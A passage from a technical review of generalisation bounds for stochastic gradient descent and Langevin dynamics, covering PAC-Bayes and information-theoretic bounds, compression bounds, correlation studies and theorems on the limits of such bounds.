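where δ is at most η and c₁ limits how far the gradient of one example can lie from the average gradient. Their rate follows from balancing the two terms. If σ is proportional to n^(−γ), the flatness term shrinks as n^(−2γ) and the path term as n^(−(1−γ)). A larger γ improves the flatness term and worsens the path term. They shrink equally fast when 2γ = 1 − γ, so γ = 1/3 and the bound is of order n^(−2/3). Wang and Mao's bound is of order (nb)^(−1/3) for batches of size b. Ignoring constants, n = 60,000 and b = 100 give 0.0007 for the new rate and 0.0055 for the old one.

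The calculation keeps the number of steps fixed as n grows. Engineers more often fix the number of passes through the data, so the number of steps grows in proportion to n. The path term then shrinks only as n^(−1/2)/σ, and the best overall rate is n^(−1/3).

The theorem also contains an error, as a model with a single weight θ shows. Let each example x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be −xθ for θ between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range. Suppose SGD starts at θ = 0 and takes k steps of size 1/k, with all n examples in every batch. The final weight is then the average of the examples. Its true loss is 0 and its training loss is minus the square of that average, so the expected gap is 1/n.

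In this model c₀ and c₁ are both 1. With σ = 0.1 the flatness term is practically zero, because symmetric noise doesn't change the average of a linear loss. The path term is at most √(200/k)/n. For k = 20,000 the stated bound is therefore at most about 0.1/n, which is a tenth of the true gap.

The proof by Xiong and colleagues adds up the KL divergence incorrectly. Two runs on samples that differ in one example can move apart by the same distance at every step. After k steps they are then k times as far apart as after one, and the KL divergence between their noisy weights is k² times as large. The proof adds a fixed amount per step, which gives only a factor of k. Adding up steps works for Neu and colleagues because the noise from every step stays in their noisy copy of the weights.

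The bound can keep its n^(−2/3) rate for a fixed number of steps if replacing one training example moves the final weights by a distance of order 1/n. But when the loss is not convex, the constant in front can grow exponentially with training time, because runs on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss separate quickly.

Xiong and colleagues compared the two constructions on a three-layer network for MNIST and on AlexNet for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.005. The bound with accumulating noise rose steadily with every epoch. Their own bound stayed nearly level, was always lower, and was closer in shape to the measured gap. When they clipped large gradients on CIFAR-10, the network overfitted less and their bound rose more slowly than the older one. Widening the MNIST network from 64 to 512 units lowered the bound, while adding filters to AlexNet raised it slightly.

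These results are weak evidence for the new construction, even apart from the error in the theorem. Using σ = 0.005 for both constructions puts the older one at a disadvantage, because its accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 after 10,000 steps. A smaller σ per step would have avoided this. The plotted curves are also not guarantees, because Xiong and colleagues set R, which measures the spread of the loss, to 1 in both bounds, although they trained with the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit.

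### Imaginary runs that adapt to the real one

These proofs use the same noise for every run, whereas Peng and colleagues let the imaginary run depend on everything in the real one, including the sample and the final weights. They shift the final weights towards their average over many runs, mostly along directions in which the loss is flat. The shifted weights contain less information about the sample, so the path term shrinks, but the bound gains a penalty for the difference between the generalisation gaps of the real and shifted weights.

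They trained six residual networks on CIFAR-10 at each setting of batch size and learning rate. Their bound on the cross-entropy gap followed the measured gap across these settings and was only a few per cent larger.

This accuracy comes mostly from held-out data. The penalty depends on the gradient and curvature of the true loss, which Peng and colleagues estimated on validation sets. The product of the path and flatness terms was close to zero, so the penalty made up nearly the whole bound. They acknowledge that no one can use the bound to certify a network from its training data, because it depends on the true loss.

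*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the shape of the noise at each step depend on earlier steps of the run. For example, it could follow the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser uses to scale its steps. But the prior can't depend on the run, so its noise will generally have a different shape, and the bound includes the KL divergence between the two noise distributions. For a million weights, noise variances that differ by 10% add about 2,300 to the KL at every step. This term disappears only if the noise follows a rule that the prior can also use, such as one fixed in advance.

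### Deterministic training from a random start

*Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) uses the distribution over final weights that results from random initialisation. It calculates the density of this distribution at the weights a run reaches, then puts that density into the single-draw PAC-Bayes bound, with the initial distribution as the prior π.

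Without noise, the flow of probability is just −ρₜ∇L, so the density at the current weights of a run θₜ changes at the rate

d ln ρₜ(θₜ)/dt = H(θₜ),

where H is again the sum of the curvatures of the training loss, which is the trace of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Positive curvature raises the density because it brings neighbouring runs closer together, and negative curvature lowers it. The log ratio in the PAC-Bayes bound is then

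ln(ρ_T(θ_T)/π(θ_T)) = ln(π(θ₀)/π(θ_T)) + ∫₀ᵀ H(θₜ) dt.

For a Gaussian initialisation with standard deviation σ, the first term on the right is (|θ_T|² − |θ₀|²)/(2σ²), so it depends only on how much the squared norm of the weights grew. Both terms come from the training run, with no hypothetical noise added. With high probability over the sample and the initialisation, the bound holds for the final weights θ_T themselves.

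The log ratio grows with training time because the curvature stays positive after the weights have stopped moving. Runs that end in the same valley keep approaching its lowest point, so the distribution of the final weights tends towards isolated points, for which the KL divergence from π is infinite. If H stays at 100 and the norm of the weights doesn't change, the log ratio is 10,000 after 100 units of time. With n = 60,000, δ = 0.01 and no training error, the small-kl version of the bound then limits the true error to 15%. After 1,000 units the limit is 81%, although the network may have hardly changed.

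Stopping early would keep the bound small, but the engineer has to choose the stopping time T without looking at the data. Clerico and colleagues relax this requirement by adding ln K to the log ratio, which lets the engineer use the data to choose among K stopping times. For 100 candidates, ln K is only 4.6.

With finite steps of size η, the integral becomes a sum of ln(1/(1 − ηaᵢ)) over all steps and all curvatures aᵢ. The proof requires ηaᵢ to be at most 1/2 at every step, which ensures that two different starting points can't lead to the same weights. A single direction at this limit adds 0.69 to the sum per step, or about 6,900 over 10,000 steps. Ordinary training often breaks this condition. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on neural networks typically raises the largest curvature to about 2/η, four times the limit.

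The method also covers SGD, momentum and most other iterative algorithms, provided each update is smooth and reversible. In the worst case the sum grows in proportion to the number of weights, but Clerico and colleagues show that the relevant curvature stays bounded as a simple random-features model grows.

### Replacing β by b/η

A cruder approach is to take a bound for SGLD and insert a temperature for SGD. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that generate images by learning to remove noise from them. The generalisation gap here is the difference between the denoising loss on new images and on the training images.

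They prove a bound only for SGLD, by applying the path bound of Mou and colleagues to the denoising loss under an assumption about how widely that loss varies. In a test on 8,192 points from a mixture of nine Gaussians, they compared the generalisation gap with √(ηβ × (average squared gradient norm)/n). This quantity was much larger than the gap but correlated well with it, especially at large β.

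For optimisers without added noise, Dupuis and colleagues reason that the variance of a batch gradient is of order 1/b and replace β by b/η. The step size cancels, and they drop the factor 1/n, leaving

b × (average squared gradient norm).

They describe this step as a heuristic. They averaged the norm over the last 200 steps of training with Adam, for several learning rates and batch sizes. This average correlated very well with the generalisation gap on small datasets of butterfly and flower photographs, and strongly for most settings on MNIST. The correlation was related to the training loss and seemed more relevant close to convergence.

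The substitution leaves out the size of the gradient noise. With b = 128 and η = 0.1, it gives β = 1,280 however small the gradients are, whereas the earlier conversion gave values up to 2.6 billion. Gradient norms may still rank training runs correctly, since large gradients late in training often accompany a poor fit or disagreement between examples. But the quantity has no fixed scale, so it can't bound the error of a particular network.

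The same paper also proves a bound that applies directly to Adam. It uses the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the weights that the optimiser visits late in training. This length also correlated well with the gap on the photographs. The bound also contains a term for the mutual information between the path and the sample, which is hard to estimate, and Dupuis and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

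### SGD as the zero-temperature limit

SGLD becomes SGD when β is infinite, so a bound that stays small at very low temperature might also apply to SGD. To test this, Maurer and colleagues trained the same networks with plain SGD on the same 8,000 images and compared the test errors with their calibrated bounds for SGLD at β = 64,000.

| Data and network | Test error, SGD | Calibrated bound, SGLD |
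|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 14.2% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 14.2% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.3% | 20.3% |

SGD's test error was below the bound in every case. SGD also had a lower test error than SGLD on five of the six networks. The exception was VGG-16, where SGD's error was 9.3% and SGLD's was 9.0%.

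Maurer and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the method for networks trained by SGD, although this would still require all the SGLD runs. They call the results preliminary and say only that the guarantees may transfer.

The theory doesn't guarantee that SGD stays below the SGLD bound. SGD adds no Gaussian noise that could erase the influence of its starting weights, so bad starting weights could lead to a solution that SGLD would rarely visit. The table also covers only true labels, for which both algorithms do well. Datasets with a moderate share of wrong labels would be a harder test, since SGD might memorise labels that SGLD at β = 64,000 can't fit.

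SGD's stationary distribution is still unknown, and Maurer and colleagues' 2026 theorem covers only processes that settle at or near the Gibbs posterior. The other 2026 papers avoid needing the stationary distribution by using noise that exists only in the analysis.

### A usable number for an ordinary network

Only Clerico and colleagues offer a guarantee computable from one ordinary training run. It is informative only if the steps are small, the training is short and the total curvature stays low. The bounds with imaginary noise hold on average over samples and require either the true loss or many training runs, so a value estimated from one run is not a guarantee.

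Maurer and colleagues' calibrated estimate is the most usable one for a network trained by SGD. It needs no held-out data, and it exceeded the test error by 0.7 to 14 percentage points in the six cases. But it relies on two unproved assumptions about SGLD and a third about the transfer to SGD, so an engineer who needs a guarantee still has to hold out some data.

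## What it would take for a bound to explain generalisation

A guarantee on a trained network's error would be useful even if nobody knew why the network did well. The claim that bounds for Langevin dynamics explain why SGD generalises is more ambitious. It depends on four premises:

1. The bound is true of Langevin dynamics.
2. SGD behaves enough like Langevin dynamics for the bound to carry over.
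3. The bound is non-vacuous at the settings engineers use.
4. The quantity in the bound is what makes the difference between good and bad generalisation.

Harel et al. and others have proved such bounds for Langevin dynamics itself. It is harder to make the dynamics resemble SGD while keeping the bound non-vacuous. The time-independent bound is non-vacuous only when β is below about n, while the noise in SGD usually seems to correspond to a much larger β. Lowering the temperature to match SGD therefore makes the bound vacuous. A bound can also be true, tight and applicable to SGD without explaining why SGD generalises, so the premise about the quantity in the bound needs its own argument.

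### Certifying and explaining

A held-out test set gives a close estimate of a network's true error for any architecture and optimiser, but does not explain it. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes a validation set as a measurement after the fact, which gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. The paper treats a meaningful bound as a theory that predicts how algorithms behave in a wide range of conditions and can help researchers design new ones.

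Some bounds for SGD are close to measuring error on held-out data. In the conditional mutual information framework, a coin toss for each of n pairs of examples decides which example to train on. The bound is small if the trained network reveals little about the coin tosses. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that this approach tends to give non-vacuous bounds for SGD, but that they either hold only on average or bound the error on the n unused examples instead of the true error.

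An explanation also depends on the comparison it is meant to account for, which is usually between true and random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues later turned this comparison into a test: a good measure of generalisation can't have the same value in both cases. But any valid bound on the true error that is non-vacuous on the true labels passes automatically, as does the error on a held-out set. In a balanced two-class problem, the true error on random labels is 0.5, so a valid bound must be at least 0.5 there, while a non-vacuous bound on the true labels is below 0.5.

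Differences between networks that have all learned something are harder to explain. In Harel and colleagues' experiments at β = n, SVHN had the smallest bound of the three datasets but the largest measured generalisation gap. The bounds differed almost entirely because the untrained networks had different losses.

A third comparison is between SGD and other optimisers. The time-independent bound can't be evaluated for SGD or Adam, since neither has a known stationary distribution, so it can't account for differences between them. Worst-case theory has a similar limit, since it doesn't explain why optimisation selects some solutions with zero training error over others (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

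### The case that bounds explain

Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds were the first evidence that PAC-Bayes theory could give useful bounds for networks with many more weights than examples. They trained small networks on a two-class version of MNIST with SGD, then replaced the weights with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted its centre and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. For a network with about 470,000 weights and 55,000 training images, the KL divergence was about 5,100. The bound on the randomised network's error was 16%, compared with a measured error of about 3%. With random labels the bound was vacuous. The guarantee covers the optimised distribution, not the network that SGD produced.

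Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such bounds do explain why large networks generalise. His main tool is an older and simpler bound, which also covers a single network without any noise. Give each possible predictor h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap of each predictor separately, and each one may fail with probability δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for all predictors at once,

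gap of h ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound depends on the prior probability P(h) of the predictor h that training found, not on the number of possible predictors. If the prior favours predictors with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where C is the length in bits of a compressed file that stores the network. The bound can therefore be computed for a network trained with any optimiser, by measuring its training error and the size of its compressed weights.

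With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, bounding the generalisation gap by 0.1 requires compressing the trained network into a file of about 1,400 bits, or 175 bytes. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues came close enough to that size to bound the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. They trained networks in a small subspace of the possible weights and rounded the results to a few values.

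Wilson calls the principle a soft inductive bias: a model can represent almost any function but is biased towards simple ones. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a larger penalty on higher-order coefficients. It can fit pure noise, but when the data lie on a straight line, it fits a straight line. He also cites a Gaussian process that perfectly fits CIFAR-10 with some labels altered and still generalises reasonably. Its marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the prior, falls as more labels are altered, so a PAC-Bayes bound based on this probability gets worse.

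Wilson argues that the optimiser plays only a minor part. In a large network, he says, weights that fit the data and generalise vastly outnumber those that fit but don't generalise, so almost any method of finding a good fit will do. He cites the experiment by Geiping and colleagues without batch noise, and a 2022 study by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights until they found some with a low loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by SGD. However, if a share p of random weights fits the training set, the search takes about 1/p draws. Even a KL divergence of ln(1/p) = 600, which is small for 60,000 images, would mean e⁶⁰⁰ draws, so random search works only on very small training sets.

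If Wilson is right, SGD and Langevin dynamics would do well for the same reason, so an explanation of generalisation doesn't need to show that they behave alike. A bound would have to measure how strongly the prior favours good solutions, not the noise in training.

### A tight bound can still miss the cause

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether such bounds track the cause of generalisation. One of the two weaknesses they found in the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues is that the compressed network has a large training error, which rises towards the test error as n grows, whereas the original network's training error is usually near zero. The bound is tight mainly because the compressed network fits the training data about as poorly as new data, which doesn't explain why the original network does well.

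Second, the KL divergence hardly changes with the size of the training set. Zhang and Louis object that it therefore fails to reflect how much harder or easier the problem becomes with more data. This objection seems less damaging, because researchers choose the subspace size in advance and the description length depends mostly on that choice.

Zhang and Louis also tested PACBAYES_ORIG, which they describe as one of the measures thought to be most reliable. It grows with the squared length of the weights and shrinks as the trained network tolerates more Gaussian noise, so it resembles the Gaussian KL formula. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of examples. The test errors differed clearly, falling fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, but PACBAYES_ORIG was almost the same on all three datasets.

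An alternative is to apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the functions a network computes rather than to its weights. If p is again the probability that random weights fit the whole training set, the bound on the true error of a network drawn at random from those that fit is about 1 − exp(−ln(1/p)/n). For example, with n = 10,000 and ln(1/p) = 1,000 it is 9.5%. Zhang and Louis estimated p with Gaussian processes, as Mingard and colleagues did. Their bound was close to the measured errors, ranked the three datasets correctly and rose steadily as more labels were corrupted.

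But this bound doesn't depend on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it may describe the Gaussian process better than the network, and that it can't capture feature learning, in which the network adapts its internal representation to the data. They use it as a reference for testing other measures, not as a complete explanation.

The table shows how four quantities respond to the three comparisons.

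| Quantity | True or random labels | Easier or harder dataset | SGD or Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| βL₀, in the time-independent bound | almost the same | almost the same for equal numbers of classes | not defined |
| PACBAYES_ORIG | usually insensitive to corrupted labels | almost the same | small change in scale |
| ln(1/p), estimated by a Gaussian process | larger for corrupted labels | larger for harder datasets | the same by construction |
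| Area under the loss curve, from SGLD runs | larger for random labels | larger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST in comparable networks | not defined |

The entry for the area on different datasets is inferred from the calibrated bounds that Maurer and colleagues report at β = 8n, where the training error was small.

### What correlation tests can show

If a measure captures the cause of generalisation, it should change in the right direction when a setting such as width, depth or batch size changes. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and computing more than 40 measures for each. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A measure that ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly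 scores 0.5.

Many measures from generalisation bounds turned out to correlate negatively with generalisation. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the bounds are too loose to be useful as guarantees and also rank models incorrectly.

Later in 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that an average over many comparisons can hide failures. For example, a measure may score well overall but move in the wrong direction whenever only the network width changes. They proposed judging a measure by its worst performance across different kinds of change, because a measure that reflects a cause should work under all of them. According to Zhang and Louis, both studies support the view that no single measure explains generalisation under every change of settings.

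The same test gives a mixed result for the bound of Harel and colleagues. On MNIST, their results for the six temperatures between β = 0.03n and 2n form 15 pairs. The bound ranks 11 in the same order as the measured gap and 3 in the opposite order, for a correlation of 0.53. The correlation between the bound and the test error is −0.93, because less noise reduced the test error while raising the bound. Anyone claiming that a bound tracks generalisation therefore has to specify whether they mean the gap or the test error.

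A measure's correlation with test error can also depend on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis computed the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all routes through a network, for a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST. With SGD, it was around 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not change steadily, although the test error was almost the same.

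One cause is that the weights of networks with normalisation layers can grow without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying such weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but multiplies the |m|² term in the Gaussian KL formula by 100. Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable schedule of rising learning rates produces this growth while the network computes the same function at every step.

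They also discuss the objection that measures should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which solution training finds. They accept this when the predictions change, but object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the predictions don't.

### Uniform convergence and mirrored noise

Four theoretical results set limits on what bounds can do. They make different assumptions, so each has different consequences for Langevin dynamics.

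The best-known of these results, from Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter in 2019, concerns uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap for every predictor in a set at once. They showed that such bounds can fail even if the set contains only predictors that the algorithm is likely to find. Their main example is a linear classifier that gradient descent trains on inputs with many noisy coordinates.

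In a simplified version, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times √0.001, and a million Gaussian noise coordinates with a total squared length of about 2. With n = 1,000 training examples, the first gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. In suitable units, a new example then scores about 1 in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the true error is practically zero. A training example scores about 3, because its own noise is part of the weights.

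Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, but each of its examples scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. A bound that holds for every likely predictor on nearly every sample must therefore allow for a difference of 1 between the error on the sample and the true error. This makes the bound vacuous, even though the gap on the original sample is almost zero.

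This argument also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds. The small-kl theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so we can apply it to the mirrored sample and a posterior trained on the original. If that posterior has a true error of ε and misclassifies the whole mirrored sample, then kl(1, ε) = ln(1/ε), and its KL divergence from any prior that doesn't depend on the sample must be at least about n ln(1/ε). Substituting this into the theorem with zero training error gives a bound of about 1 − ε, so a predictor with a true error of 5% gets a bound of about 95%.

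The argument doesn't apply to Langevin dynamics at high temperature. The KL divergence there is at most βL₀, or about 0.69β for two classes, so it can reach 3n, the value for ε = 0.05, only if β is above about 4.3n. At smaller β, the noise in the weights prevents them from storing the noise in the inputs this precisely. The argument therefore limits bounds for Langevin dynamics at low temperature and bounds for SGD that use a fixed prior. It doesn't limit bounds whose priors are built from part of the training sample, like those of Negrea and colleagues, because these priors depend on the sample.

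Negrea and colleagues replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still work if it is applied to a simplified substitute for the trained predictor. In the example, deleting the weights on the noise coordinates gives a classifier with practically the same true error, and its error on the mirrored sample is also zero. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* objects that such replies need either a substitute predictor or a restricted setting, and don't yet provide tight bounds for modern networks on real data.

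### Thresholds on a line

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, study a much simpler task, in which the inputs are whole numbers and the correct label is +1 above some unknown threshold and −1 otherwise. Any algorithm that returns a threshold consistent with the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to reach an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however many possible inputs there are.

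A PAC-Bayes bound for this algorithm does depend on the number of possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from N numbers and the algorithm returns a threshold at one of the 50 training inputs. The threshold varies over roughly N/50 numbers from sample to sample, so the KL divergence between the algorithm's output and any prior is about ln(N/50) or more. This is about 17 for N = 10⁹ and 226 for N = 10¹⁰⁰, and the larger value makes the bound vacuous with 50 examples.

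A different algorithm could round its threshold to a coarse grid, but it would then fail on a distribution that puts all the inputs between two grid points. Livni and Moran prove that for every algorithm and every number K, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the KL divergence exceeds K or the true error exceeds 1/4. This is true for any prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the distribution.

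For Langevin dynamics the KL divergence can't exceed βL₀, so if L₀ stays bounded, the theorem implies that Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature fails to learn some threshold problems. The bound remains valid, but the noise makes the learned threshold too imprecise.

The theorem has little practical reach. For 50 examples, the number of possible inputs has to be so large that taking its logarithm 50 times in a row still leaves an enormous number, and inputs stored on a computer never come close to this. The hard distribution also depends on the algorithm. Livni and Moran show that if the input distribution is fixed beforehand, a prior on a small grid of thresholds gives a good bound.

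The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of Livni and Moran's paper records an objection that they had not used the tightest PAC-Bayes bound. They replied that Seeger's small-kl version can also fail.

### Gradient descent in very high dimensions

In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) ask whether bounds based on mutual information or KL divergence can prove a result already established by stability arguments. For convex losses with bounded slopes and weights confined to a ball of radius 1, those arguments prove that suitably tuned gradient descent has a generalisation gap of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

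One of their examples has 2n² weights. Each training example is a vector with a single 1 in a random position, and the loss is minus the weight in that position. After n² steps of size 1/n^1.5, gradient descent has put a weight of 1/√n in each position that occurred in the sample and zero elsewhere. For n = 10,000, the training loss is −0.01 and the true loss is practically zero, so the gap is 0.01. But the weights amount to a list of the training examples, so one can tell from them which example of nearly every pair was in the training set, and the bound based on conditional mutual information is about 2.4. The bound is much larger than the gap because the weights contain a lot of information about the sample, almost none of which affects the loss.

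Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights could hide such a list, but Haghifam and colleagues prove that it doesn't help in another example, where the number of weights grows like n²2ⁿ. For n = 20 there are about 630 million weights, and gradient descent moves some 600 of them by 0.005 each. These are the weights whose input was zero in every training example. Hiding them would take noise of 0.005 per weight, which across all the weights has a length of about 125, while the ball the weights lie in has radius 1. Noise weak enough to keep the loss low therefore leaves the list readable. The bound stays above a fixed constant at every noise level, while the true gap shrinks like 1/√n. A version for PAC-Bayes bounds uses the average of the posteriors over samples as the prior, and Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether another prior could do better.

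These theorems cover gradient descent without noise and with noise added only at the end, so they cast doubt on bounds for SGD that use noise only in the analysis. Haghifam and colleagues say the theorems explain why the bound of Neu and colleagues is suboptimal. The theorems do not cover noise added throughout training. Haghifam and colleagues also leave open whether the Gibbs posterior would be a better substitute for gradient descent.

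In the example with 630 million weights, it would not help at β of order n. The true loss has a curvature of about 1 in every direction, so noise of this strength would push the weights to the edge of the ball and raise the loss by about 0.5. The bound for Langevin dynamics would remain small, but the weights would no longer resemble those found by gradient descent. The approach fails in this example because the loss is steep in so many directions. Real networks may have far fewer steep directions, so the theorem doesn't show that the approach fails for them.

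### No bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues ask whether a bound can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every data distribution. They start with bounds that depend only on the training set and the trained predictor.

Let C be the complexity term of such a bound, and suppose an algorithm picks the predictor with the smallest C among all those with zero training error. When there are too few examples to determine the correct predictor, this algorithm must make large errors on some distributions, so the C of the predictor it picks must be large there for the bound to hold. The correct predictor also has zero training error, so its C is at least as large. An algorithm that finds the correct predictor would therefore have no error but a large bound.

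The quantitative theorem of Gastpar and colleagues uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, any estimate of the true error is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. They argue that the theorem covers many norm-based and flatness-based measures, but acknowledge that other researchers classify these bounds differently.

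The bound of Harel and colleagues also depends on the algorithm, through β and the initial distribution. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich set of problems, no bound of this kind can be tight for it on all distributions. In their main example, an algorithm learns a suitable subset of parity functions, and on some distributions any estimate of its error is off by at least 1/4.

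The number 1/4 reflects what happens when a sample fits two parities and the algorithm outputs one of them. Its true error is 0 if that parity generated the labels and 1/2 if the other did, so the best single estimate, 1/4, is wrong by 1/4 in both cases. For a similar task with 11 labels, the two errors are 0 and 10/11, and Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit of 0.45.

The trade-off applies to Langevin bounds that use only the algorithm and the sample. It doesn't invalidate them or prevent them from being tight on particular datasets, but it means that a tight bound must rely on some assumption about the data, even if only implicitly through the choice of prior. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that future work focus on specific combinations of algorithms and distributions.

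### Whether temperature makes the difference

For Langevin dynamics, an assumption about the data enters the bound through the training error. A good fit at high temperature is evidence of a real pattern in the data, but the bound does not explain why the fit is good.

Temperature doesn't seem to be what keeps the generalisation gap small, since on MNIST the gap stayed small even without noise, where the bound is infinite. A bound can guarantee that the gap stays below some value without explaining why it is much smaller than that.

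The area under the loss curve and ln(1/p) are better candidates for explaining generalisation. Both depend on how well the prior over functions suits the problem, which supports Wilson's view that generalisation comes mainly from a preference for simple solutions. Zhang and Louis found that ln(1/p) tracks dataset difficulty, but the evidence for the area is mainly a few small experiments by Maurer and colleagues.

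A stronger test would hold β fixed, change one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the dataset or the share of wrong labels, and check whether the area predicts each change in test error. It would still not settle how optimisers compare, because the estimate of ln(1/p) ignores the optimiser, the area requires runs of Langevin dynamics, and measures computed from the weights of SGD can change greatly when the predictions hardly change.
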